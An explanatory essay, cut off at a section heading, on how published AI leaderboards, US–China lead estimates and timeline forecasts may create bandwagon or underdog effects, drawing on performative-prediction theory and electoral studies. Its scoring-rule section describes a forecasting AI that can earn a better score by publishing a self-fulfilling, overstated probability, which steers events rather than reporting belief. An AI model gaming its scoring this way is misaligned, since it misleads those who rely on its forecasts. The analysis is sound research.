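# Bandwagon and underdog effects from published forecasts of who leads in AI

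## Leaderboards, lead estimates and timeline forecasts, and how people can react to them

A bandwagon effect occurs when reporting that one side leads a contest increases its lead, and an underdog effect occurs when the report reduces it. Both terms come from research on elections, where a poll may draw voters toward the leading candidate or the trailing one. Artificial intelligence now has counterparts to these polls. Testing companies rank new AI models within days of release, officials and analysts estimate how many months the United States is ahead of China, and forecasters predict when more capable systems will arrive. Publishing these figures may change the contest because their readers include the investors, executives and officials whose decisions determine how fast AI advances and who leads.

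A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by test scores or by users' votes. On December 8, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, topped the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 65 points. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

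A lead estimate is a published figure for how far one company or country is ahead of another, usually in months or score points. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, put the American lead over China at "somewhere in the order of six months or so" at Harvard in October 2026 (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

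A timeline forecast is a published estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In July, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) projected in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that around March 7, 2027, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

### How votes and test scores become rankings

LMArena, or simply Arena, ranks models by popular vote. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, describes the procedure. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two models without knowing which models they are, and rates one against the other. The site turns these pairwise votes into an Elo rating, a scale that comes from chess. On the standard Elo scale, if model A stands d points above model B, the share of votes that A should win is

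1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model with a 400-point lead wins ten votes for each one it loses. With a 100-point lead it wins about 64 votes in 100, and with a 10-point lead about 51, so a model can rank first even though almost half the voters prefer the runner-up.

The result also depends on what visitors ask for. When the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Kimi beat the best public American models in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In the broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios reported both results in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but the title is a much stronger claim than either result supports.

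Artificial Analysis uses tests instead of votes. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), each worth a quarter. The machine-learning writer Raschka gives the example of the French model Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories, for an overall score of about 26. Overall scores also change when the tests change. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5. In September, a revision to the index that brought in newer tests doubled the gap to six points, with Fable 5 at 50 according to Artificial Analysis and Kimi K3 at 44 according to a copy of the announcement in The Code.

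A larger revision, version 5, followed on October 27. According to Huxiu, it raised the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers from 45% to 60%, and gave 55% of the total weight to four complex, multi-step tasks that a model must complete on its own. On one of the new tests, which covers autonomous research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a leading Chinese model, scored 13%.

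Item response theory, a method from exam scoring, reduces the dependence on hand-picked weights. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed scores, giving each of its five subject areas equal weight. The curve relating ability to score flattens near 0 and 100 percent, so when two models both do very well on a test, a small difference in their scores can reflect a large difference in ability. The research group Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index the same way, but adds a number for how sharply scores on each benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) respond to ability.

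### From scores to months, and from months to dates

Stating a lead in months requires release dates. Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last day on which the best American model scored the same or lower, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time between those two days. It averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to fourteen. The fourteen-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

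Companies release models at intervals of weeks or months, so the follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. An analyst can measure back to the American model just above, to the one just below, or to a smooth line through all of them. There is also a choice of direction. A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position, which makes it a forecast. scaling01 worked out several of these for Kimi K3 in the days after its announcement, using a preliminary score for the Epoch index:

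| Method | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch index, fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch index, time for the Chinese trend to reach Mythos Preview's score | 11 |

All five figures describe the same model in the same month. Someone could have chosen a defensible method to report either that China had caught up or that it was nearly a year behind.

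The same lead in months can also represent different gaps in capability. Epoch AI found that after the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, the top score on its index rose by about 14 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take roughly seven months. Yet for the first part of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 8 points but only four months behind the best closed ones. (Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the lag for Chinese models is similar.) The most likely explanation is that the best models were improving faster by 2026, so a one-month lead represented a larger capability gap than it had in 2024.

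Timeline forecasts come from extrapolation or from asking people. The March 2027 date for matching Mythos Preview comes from a line that the blogger scaling01 drew through past Chinese scores. The line crosses 161, scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, in that month. The 90% band around the line runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, but it doesn't account for uncertainty in the 161 estimate. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, asks its users questions such as when someone will first build, test and announce a general AI system. Researchers usually quote the median answer, which has half the forecasts before it and half after, but doesn't show how widely they are spread.

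One major model release can shift a leaderboard, a lead estimate and a timeline forecast in the same week. Björkegren notes that major releases in 2023 and 2024 coincided with forecasts of earlier dates for general AI.

### Six months or 3 percent

In the autumn of 2026, American experts mostly put the US lead over China at six months. Sullivan gave that figure, and Volz and Metz reported in September in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (2026) that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. They cautioned that the number obscures a complicated relationship, but officials use it anyway. Other estimates were shorter. The newsletter Interconnects lowered its range from 6–9 months to 3–5 after Kimi K3 appeared, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the lead at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

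Reports that compare scores made the US and China look nearly level. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence's own series showed an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year, then 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By early October, China Daily was quoting the same series at about 3%.

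A gap in test scores and a lag in months can both be accurate for the same models. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 96% on a test today, and the following country's best scores 93%, the same as the leader's best model of six months ago. The follower is then six months behind, and its score is 3 points lower, or about 3% of the leader's score. On a harder test where the leader's current model scores 60%, the item-response formula predicts about 45% for the follower's. The gap is now about 15 points, or a quarter of the leader's score, but the lag is still six months because the leader's older model would also have scored about 45%.

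CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how much an estimated lead can depend on the choice of tests. CAISI put the Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. On three competition-mathematics tests, the model scored 96% or 97%, against 96% to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages, and 32% against 71% on a set of hacking challenges. An article based only on the mathematics scores would have reported a tie. CAISI points out that the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish implied a lag of about two months. The lag also differs by field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 in overall ability but one from February 2026 in hacking.

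A percentage gap is therefore the weakest of these measures unless the reader knows how hard the tests were. In October, for example, less than three weeks after China Daily reported a gap of 3 percent, version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index scored the best American model at 58 and the best Chinese one at 46, a gap of 21 percent. By December 8 the scores were 65 and 47, so the gap had grown from 12 points to 18 under the same rules. The gap in January was 4 points, but that was on an older version of the index and can't be compared directly with the later figures. Estimates in months were also rising by then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might reach nine months.

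### What the figures leave out

Leaderboards and lead estimates normally cover only released models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 argued in July that American companies were holding back their strongest systems, partly because of legal uncertainty, and that Kimi K3 had caught up with a generation they had already moved past. If so, the measured gap was smaller than the real one. Rankings also become outdated quickly. Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

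Test scores do not measure computing capacity either, although it limits how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. Two countries with equal scores but very unequal hardware would not stay equal for long. Sullivan said that China produces about 4 percent as many chips as the American company Nvidia, and that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each control more than 36 times the computing power of DeepSeek.

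A country can supply much of the AI that people use even if its models trail on every leaderboard. China Daily reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used over the thirty days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. However, OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its customers can easily switch models.

### Four effects and their audiences

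Publishing any of these figures could have four effects. The bandwagon effect widens the lead because the top-ranked company attracts more investors, customers and engineers. The underdog effect narrows the lead, for instance when a government sees its companies trailing and pays for their chips. The closeness effect makes both sides try harder when they learn that the gap is small. The discouragement effect makes a competitor reduce its effort or quit when it learns that it is far behind.

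Bandwagon and underdog effects, which change the gap between competitors, overlap with closeness and discouragement effects, which change how hard competitors try. A follower who gives up leaves the leader further ahead, so discouragement can cause a bandwagon effect. But if the leader also relaxes because it sees no close rival, the gap may stay the same while progress slows.

Audiences can react differently to the same news about who leads, and the coverage of Kimi K3 had several examples. Axios wrote that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. It saw a risk that investors would value American AI companies less and doubt the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. It expected some business customers to choose the cheaper model, which would help the follower. An analyst it quoted expected a "code red"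 at some companies, a closeness effect. Axios also described a dilemma for the US government, because tougher safety rules could slow American companies just as China sped up, while looser ones could let dangerous capabilities out. The general public can react too, through the chatbots people use and the politicians they vote for. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* treats the open question as whether a Chinese company can top a major leaderboard for long enough to change how the market sees the contest.

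These are commentators' guesses, not evidence that the reactions took place, and the same ranking can prompt opposite guesses. The December list, with no Chinese model in the top ten, could discourage Chinese companies or their backers. The Huxiu article instead described it as a rite of passage that would push the industry to build its own methods and hardware.

A lead can also grow for reasons unrelated to publication. The same article reports that the share of Anthropic's model-development work led by Claude, its own AI, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If that speeds up Anthropic's research, its lead will widen whether or not anyone publishes a ranking. The bandwagon effect is only the part of the change that publication caused, and nobody can observe that part directly.

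### The gap, the pace and the care

Most commentary on published leads is about the gap, the difference in capability between leader and follower. The pace, how fast the competitors together advance, is a separate matter. Take two companies with 60 and 54 points on some index, and suppose that each would gain 12 points over the next year if nobody published the scores. Someone does publish them. Four of the possible results a year later are:

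| | Gap stays at 6 points | Gap shrinks to 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Together they gain 24 points, as they would have anyway | 72 and 66 | 70 and 68 |
| Together they gain 48 points | 84 and 78 | 82 and 80 |

With scores of 84 and 78, publication has doubled the speed of both companies and left the six-point gap unchanged. An observer who checked only whether the lead had grown or shrunk would find neither a bandwagon nor an underdog effect and conclude that publishing was harmless. A lead estimate in months would also mislead. Six points used to take the leader six months, and at the doubled speed they take three. The headline would be that the follower had halved the gap, even though it had not gained any points on the leader.

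Research on polls is of limited help here. Candidates' shares of the vote always add up to 100 percent, so an election has a gap between candidates but little that resembles the pace of AI development.

The table does not show how carefully competitors test their models or guard against misuse. Two companies could reach the same scores of 84 and 78 by raising more money or by moving staff out of safety testing. In the sense that matters for safety, a race is a competition in which each side speeds up or spends less on safety because it expects the other to do so. Sullivan warned of this at Harvard, describing a "race to the bottom" in which neither country takes safety measures because each is so intent on beating the other. Faster progress alone does not show that two companies are racing, since both may have found richer investors.

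Analysts can measure some of this care. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards alongside its abilities and found that it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Those results are in a separate chapter and don't affect the estimate of how far behind the model is. Safety testing can even reduce the leader's published lead, because a model that spends longer in testing comes out later, so a company could increase its published lead by testing less. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing hides about a month of their real lead.

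## When a forecast can still come true after it is published

If publishing a lead estimate changes the lead, the estimate may be wrong by the time anyone can check it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. In 1928 he argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it described and so make itself false, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction in advance, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, which would need adjusting again, and so on. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) identify this infinite regress as the source of the belief that correct public forecasts might be impossible.

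A forecast can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. In the standard self-defeating case, an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, growers believe the forecast and plant less, and the glut doesn't happen. In a self-fulfilling case, a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

Bandwagon and underdog effects don't match these two categories neatly. Suppose a lead would be 10 months if nobody published a forecast. A published forecast of 10 months fails if a bandwagon effect pushes the lead to 12 or an underdog effect cuts it to 8. A published forecast of 12 months could come true because of the bandwagon effect, even though it would have been wrong if unpublished.

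### The 1954 theorem

Two papers from 1954 showed that Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon studied bandwagon and underdog effects in elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not influence events, from public ones, which reach people who may act on them. They assumed that the forecaster can make a correct private prediction and asked whether a correct public one also exists.

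Call the published forecast x and the outcome y. The response function R gives the outcome that follows from each possible forecast:

y = R(x).

A forecast comes true if x = R(x). Such a forecast is a fixed point.

The proof for a single quantity can be drawn in a square. The bottom edge shows the published forecast, from 0 to 100 percent of the vote, and the height shows the result on the same scale. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the result equals the forecast. The result that would follow a forecast of 0 lies on the left edge, so it can't be below the diagonal, which starts at the bottom of that edge. The result that would follow a forecast of 100 percent lies on the right edge, so it can't be above the diagonal, which ends at the top. Any unbroken curve that joins these two points without leaving the square has to touch the diagonal, and the forecast at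 that point comes true.

The argument assumes that the outcome has a lower and an upper limit and that the response function is continuous, meaning its curve has no jumps. Grunberg and Modigliani also extended the result to several variables at once. In principle, then, someone could publish forecasts of the gap, the pace and safety spending that all come true.

### A lead in months

Suppose the leader will be 10 months ahead a year from now if nobody publishes a forecast, and each month of published lead spurs the follower to make up half a month. If the published forecast is x months, the actual lead will be R(x) = 10 − 0.5x. Publishing a forecast of 10 months, which would have been correct if kept private, produces a lead of 5. Publishing 5 produces 7.5. The only forecast that comes true is the solution to x = 10 − 0.5x, about 6.67 months. Publishing it cuts the lead by a third, and the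 forecast is still exactly right, so a perfect record does not show that a forecaster had no influence.

A forecaster who doesn't know the curve could start at 10 and publish each result as the next forecast. The forecasts would be 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and 6.88. Each error is half as large as the one before, and the forecasts settle at 6.67.

The same method fails when the reaction is stronger. If R(x) = 15 − 1.5x, the fixed point is 6. A forecaster who starts at 7, only a month too high, gets a result of 4.5. Publishing 4.5 gives 8.25, publishing 8.25 gives 2.63, and publishing 2.63 gives 11.06. Each result is 1.5 times as far from 6 as the one before, and publishing 11.06 would put the follower in front.

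On a straight line, revision works if the slope is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general version in 2020, in the paper that founded performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. They considered a machine-learning model that its owner repeatedly retrains on data the model has affected. Retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions.

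The philosopher Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to mean that a forecaster who kept revising would eventually catch up with the public. In their 1965 reply, Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. Their theorem was about whether a fixed point exists, not whether revision reaches it. The curve 15 − 1.5x has a fixed point at 6. Revision moves the forecast away from 6, but a forecaster who knew the curve could publish 6 at the first attempt. Nobody knows the curve for the American lead over China, and the people who estimate that lead revise their figures as new models appear. For them, the steepness of the reaction matters at least as much as the existence of a fixed point.

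### A bandwagon curve with three fixed points

Both of these curves slope downward, so each crosses the diagonal only once. A bandwagon curve slopes upward and can cross it several times. Suppose engineers and customers spread themselves among companies when the published lead is small, and flock to the leader when it is large. An S-shaped curve with this property is

R(x) = 2 + 8 / (1 + e^−(x − 6)).

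The resulting lead is close to 2 months after a low forecast and close to 10 after a high one, and it changes fastest around 6:

| Published lead (months) | Resulting lead (months) |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7.8 |
| 9.8 | 9.8 |

Forecasts of 2.2, 6 and 9.8 all come true, but 6 is unstable. A forecaster who publishes 5 and then keeps revising goes to 4.2, 3.1 and 2.4, while one who starts at 7 climbs toward 9.8. The forecaster's choice therefore determines the outcome, and accuracy is no reason to prefer 2.2 to 9.8, because later data would confirm either one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such forecasts to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

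*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. On the paper's curve, which shows how likely a run becomes after each possible forecast, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all correct.

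In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) attributes the difference between upward and downward curves to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one isn't, because the announcement determines what people do. The forecaster's credibility is then the main obstacle.

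### A threshold with no fixed point

Suppose the leading country's government starts a crash programme whenever the published gap is under 3 months, and the programme widens the gap to 8 months. If the published gap is 3 months or more, the government relaxes and the gap falls to 2. No published forecast can then come true, because every forecast below 3 months is too low and every forecast of 3 or more is too high. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, the line drops from 8 to 2 at a forecast of 3, so it jumps over the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

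*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from the Covid pandemic. If policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works, no published probability is correct. The paper proposes forecasting the outcome of each policy separately, with many cases if there is no distancing and few if there is, because these forecasts stay true after policymakers read them.

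A forecaster could likewise publish that the gap will be 8 months with a crash programme and 2 months without one. Both numbers can still be right after publication as long as the forecast affects the gap only through the government's decision. If the follower also reads the forecast and starts its own programme, both numbers may be wrong.

According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), thresholds of this kind are common because people often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. The paper cites evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, where students' likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff of a prediction score.

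### How damaging are jumps and round numbers?

Critics have attacked the continuity assumption since at least 1982, and Harel (2026) collects their objections in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. Aubert pointed out in 1982 that vote shares are not continuous, since a candidate in a town with ten voters can win 20 or 30 percent but not 25. Øfsti and Østerberg added in the same year that voters see rounded figures, so a forecast of 42.8752 percent has the same effect as one of 43. Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, used the example of shops that charge $39.99 because demand drops suddenly at $40. According to Harel, Henshel also suggested that the theorem might be logically flawless but apply to nothing.

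The dispute reached the letters page of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* in 1998. The cosmologist John Barrow had argued in a book that Simon's proof was invalid, and the reviewer Steven Durlauf replied that this "completely misses the point". Barrow answered that the fixed-point theorem cannot apply to discrete choices.

Barrow's objection is mathematically correct, but its practical importance depends on the size of the steps. In an electorate of a million, one vote is a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, so if the reaction is otherwise smooth, a forecaster can get close enough to a fixed point for any practical purpose. The objection doesn't apply to a lead measured in months, because time is continuous, but it does apply to leaderboard rank. If two companies are competing and the one forecast to come second always works harder and overtakes the other, any forecast of which will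 come first will be wrong.

Jumps in the reaction are more damaging, and smoothing them does little to help in practice. Suppose the crash programme shrinks gradually as the published gap rises from 2.9 to 3.1 months, so that the resulting gap falls steadily from 8 months to 2. A forecast of about 3.06 months then comes true, but rounding it to 3.1 produces a gap of 2 months, and rounding it to 3 produces a gap of 5. Lead estimates are usually given in whole months or as ranges, so a fixed point this sensitive to rounding would be useless.

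How often a fixed point exists is still in dispute. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had already found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

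### Finding the point

A forecaster who is sure that a fixed point exists still has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the first example, if only half of the follower's decision-makers believe the forecast, the reaction is half as strong and the fixed point moves from 6.67 to 8 months. A forecaster who wrongly expects full belief publishes 6.67 months, and the outcome is 8.33.

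Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 study of farm prices, in which mistakes of this kind don't correct themselves. When public forecasts are perfect, the price swings up and down by smaller and smaller amounts until it reaches equilibrium, but it never gets there when they are imperfect. In Palacio-Vera's own model, however, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it, if enough people are hermits and everyone learns from past errors.

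Harel argues that some reactions cannot be anticipated because they are inventions. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a way to stop it. An AI company that learns it is behind could similarly invent a training method. Harel concludes that no public forecast can be true in such cases. This seems too strong, because a response function that nobody can work out may still have a fixed point, and a forecaster could hit it by luck. The example does show that the theorem can be true without being of practical help.

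Some people may also want the forecast to fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show a coin first, and thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees and suggests that companies under price controls may deliberately create shortages to discredit the official who set the price. Harel admits that this would be hard to prove, since the companies would hide it. An AI developer could more easily make a forecast of its lead fail, because it chooses when to release its models. A delay as long as the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview could make an otherwise correct forecast of a two-month lead wrong.

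Learning the response function from experience is difficult too. Buck's test for a self-defeating forecast is whether it would have come true if the forecaster had kept it private, which nobody can observe. Harel proposes checking whether a theory's predictions were accurate before people believed it and wrong afterwards, in which case people's reactions may be the reason. This can be checked with real data, but in AI it would give weak evidence, because estimates of the lead could also have become less accurate as progress sped up, even if nobody reacted to them.

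### Forecasts that are right on average

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids the continuity assumption by requiring only that forecasts be calibrated, meaning that they match outcomes on average, both overall and within chosen groups of cases. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can achieve this however abruptly people react, as long as the outcome has upper and lower limits. The forecaster makes a long series of predictions with an algorithm that corrects for past errors, then picks one of the prediction rules from that series at random for each new forecast.

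In the crash programme example, choosing the forecast at random gets around the jump in the gap. Suppose the forecaster faces the same situation many times, publishing 2.99 months in one case out of six and 3.01 in the other five. The average forecast is about 3 months. The actual gap is 8 months after the lower forecast and 2 months after the higher one, so it also averages 3. The forecasts are right on average, although each lower forecast is wrong by about five months and each higher one by about one.

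A check that treats 2.99 and 3.01 as nearly the same number would not detect the trick, but one that separates forecasts below 3 from the others would. The guarantee for the algorithm in Perdomo's paper covers only checks like the first, which vary continuously with the forecast. The method also needs many similar cases, and there is only one contest between the United States and China. Its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many. Perdomo's theorem would be more useful for thousands of forecasts about individual students or patients.

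Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative, as Perdomo emphasizes. If an event's probability always equals whatever the forecaster publishes, a forecaster who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. A forecaster who said 0 or 100 percent would be right every time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes more generally that fixed points usually exist, but a forecast at one can have an arbitrarily bad score.

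### Why a forecaster paid for accuracy may publish something else

A forecaster who knows the fixed point may still prefer to publish a different number. Forecasting tournaments and similar schemes often use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. A common one is the Brier penalty, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. That guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

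Suppose the question is whether the leading company will still lead in a year, and a bandwagon effect makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5p when the forecaster publishes p. The fixed point is 60 percent. The forecaster's expected penalties are:

| Published probability | Resulting probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the worst score of the three. Announcing that the leader is certain to stay ahead overstates the chance by 20 percentage points, but it also makes the result easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the overstatement worsens it. A forecaster can therefore score well either by learning what will happen or by pushing events toward a more predictable outcome, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering.

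Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier penalty, there are response functions whose only fixed point scores worse than some other forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations of a simple model, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

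Uncertainty about the reaction can also bias a forecast, even if the forecaster doesn't want to steer anything. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026) study a forecaster who wants the smallest possible average squared error but doesn't know how strongly a policymaker will respond. In the example of the 10-month lead, suppose the follower is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to make up a full month for every month published. The average reaction is the same as before, so a forecast of 6.67 months still equals the expected lead. The actual lead will then be either 10 or 3.33 months, which gives an average squared error of 11.1. With a forecast of 6, the lead will be either 10 or 4 months, and the average squared error falls to 10, the lowest possible. The best forecast is therefore a month below the expected lead of 7, because a smaller published number gives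 the unpredictable follower less to react to. If the forecaster knew exactly how the follower would react, the bias would disappear.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu suggest that this feedback may help explain the record of the Federal Reserve's staff, whose inflation forecasts help set interest rates and so affect inflation. From 1980 to 2019, the forecasts were too high for some long periods and too low for others. In the late 1980s, inflation tended to be about one point higher when the forecast was one point higher, but by the mid-2000s higher forecasts went with lower inflation. Economists usually take such patterns as signs that a forecaster is irrational or minds errors in one direction more than in the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that feedback is the whole explanation, but their result means that a biased record alone does not prove that a forecaster was careless or partisan.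 The same caution applies to judging estimates of who leads in AI by their past errors.

Better payment rules can solve part of the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close as they like to a fixed point, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, which would rule out a question such as whether the lead will grow, shrink or stay the same. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits that penalize forecasters who fail them, and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate events. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that prediction markets, where many traders bet on the outcome, lead to forecasts at or near a fixed point. On the bandwagon curve, the lead could still end up at either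 2.2 or 9.8 months.

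## What published polls do to voters

Simon proved that a pollster could in principle allow for voters' reactions, but his theorem doesn't establish how strong those reactions are or which way they go. Comparing polls with election results can't answer either question, because a candidate who is gaining support will do better in both, even if nobody reads the polls. The useful evidence comes from voters who had different information about the same kind of race, either by accident or because a researcher arranged it.

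### Voting after the result is known

One such accident happened in France. All French citizens used to vote in presidential elections on the same Sunday, including those in the Caribbean, French Guiana and French Polynesia, where clocks are hours behind Paris. French television announces a forecast when the last mainland polling stations close at 8 p.m., and from 1981 to 2012 these forecasts always put the leading candidates in the right order. Voters in Polynesia could hear the forecast at about nine in the morning, before most of them had voted. These western territories have about 1.5% of the electorate, so their votes could almost never change the result. A reform moved their vote to Saturday from 2005.

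Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared turnout before and after the change. Between 2002 and 2007 it rose from 46% to 65% in the western territories, and from 55% to 64% in the eastern territories, which had always voted before the mainland result came out. Their main estimate is that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points, though other versions of the calculation give between 6 and 18. Turnout didn't change significantly in parliamentary elections, where each territory chooses its own representatives and the mainland result doesn't decide who they are. That makes it less likely that something else happening in the western territories at the same time caused the larger rise there.

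The study's evidence for a bandwagon effect is much weaker. Before the reform, the bigger a candidate's lead on the mainland, the better that candidate did in the western territories. Afterwards the relationship reversed, and Morton and colleagues conclude that western voters had been following the announced winner. But the study has only 60 results, from five territories in twelve rounds of voting, and only four of those rounds came after the reform. One or two candidates who were unpopular in the Caribbean could have produced the reversal. Even if the effect is real, the data can't show whether voters switched candidates or the loser's supporters stayed home.

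In 2017, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls while people in France were still voting in the second round of the presidential election. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* reports that turnout then fell by 3 to 4 points, with a larger drop near the Belgian border. Turnout followed similar trends in earlier elections, so it is uncertain how much of the drop the exit polls caused. Neither candidate clearly benefited, although a small underdog effect may have cut the winner's margin by about a point.

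*Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) calls Brazil's 2018 presidential election particularly strong evidence for a bandwagon effect. Problems with new fingerprint readers delayed voting, and some people were still in line when the first official counts showed Jair Bolsonaro far ahead. At voting machines that closed after the announcement, Bolsonaro's share was 5.7 points higher in the first round and 11.8 points higher in the second, after adjustments for time zone and for the voters' age, sex and schooling. Only two candidates remained in the second round, so nobody had a tactical reason to switch. Blank and spoiled ballots hardly changed, which suggests that people moved from the loser to the winner.

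The second-round figure looks too large to come from the news alone. It covers all the votes on a machine, but only the people at the end of the line could have known the count. For the news to raise Bolsonaro's share by 11.8 points, nearly 12% of a machine's voters would have had to vote late and switch to him. The machines don't record how many people voted late. Places with long delays probably differed from others in ways the adjustments didn't account for.

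### Leading in the polls and rising in them

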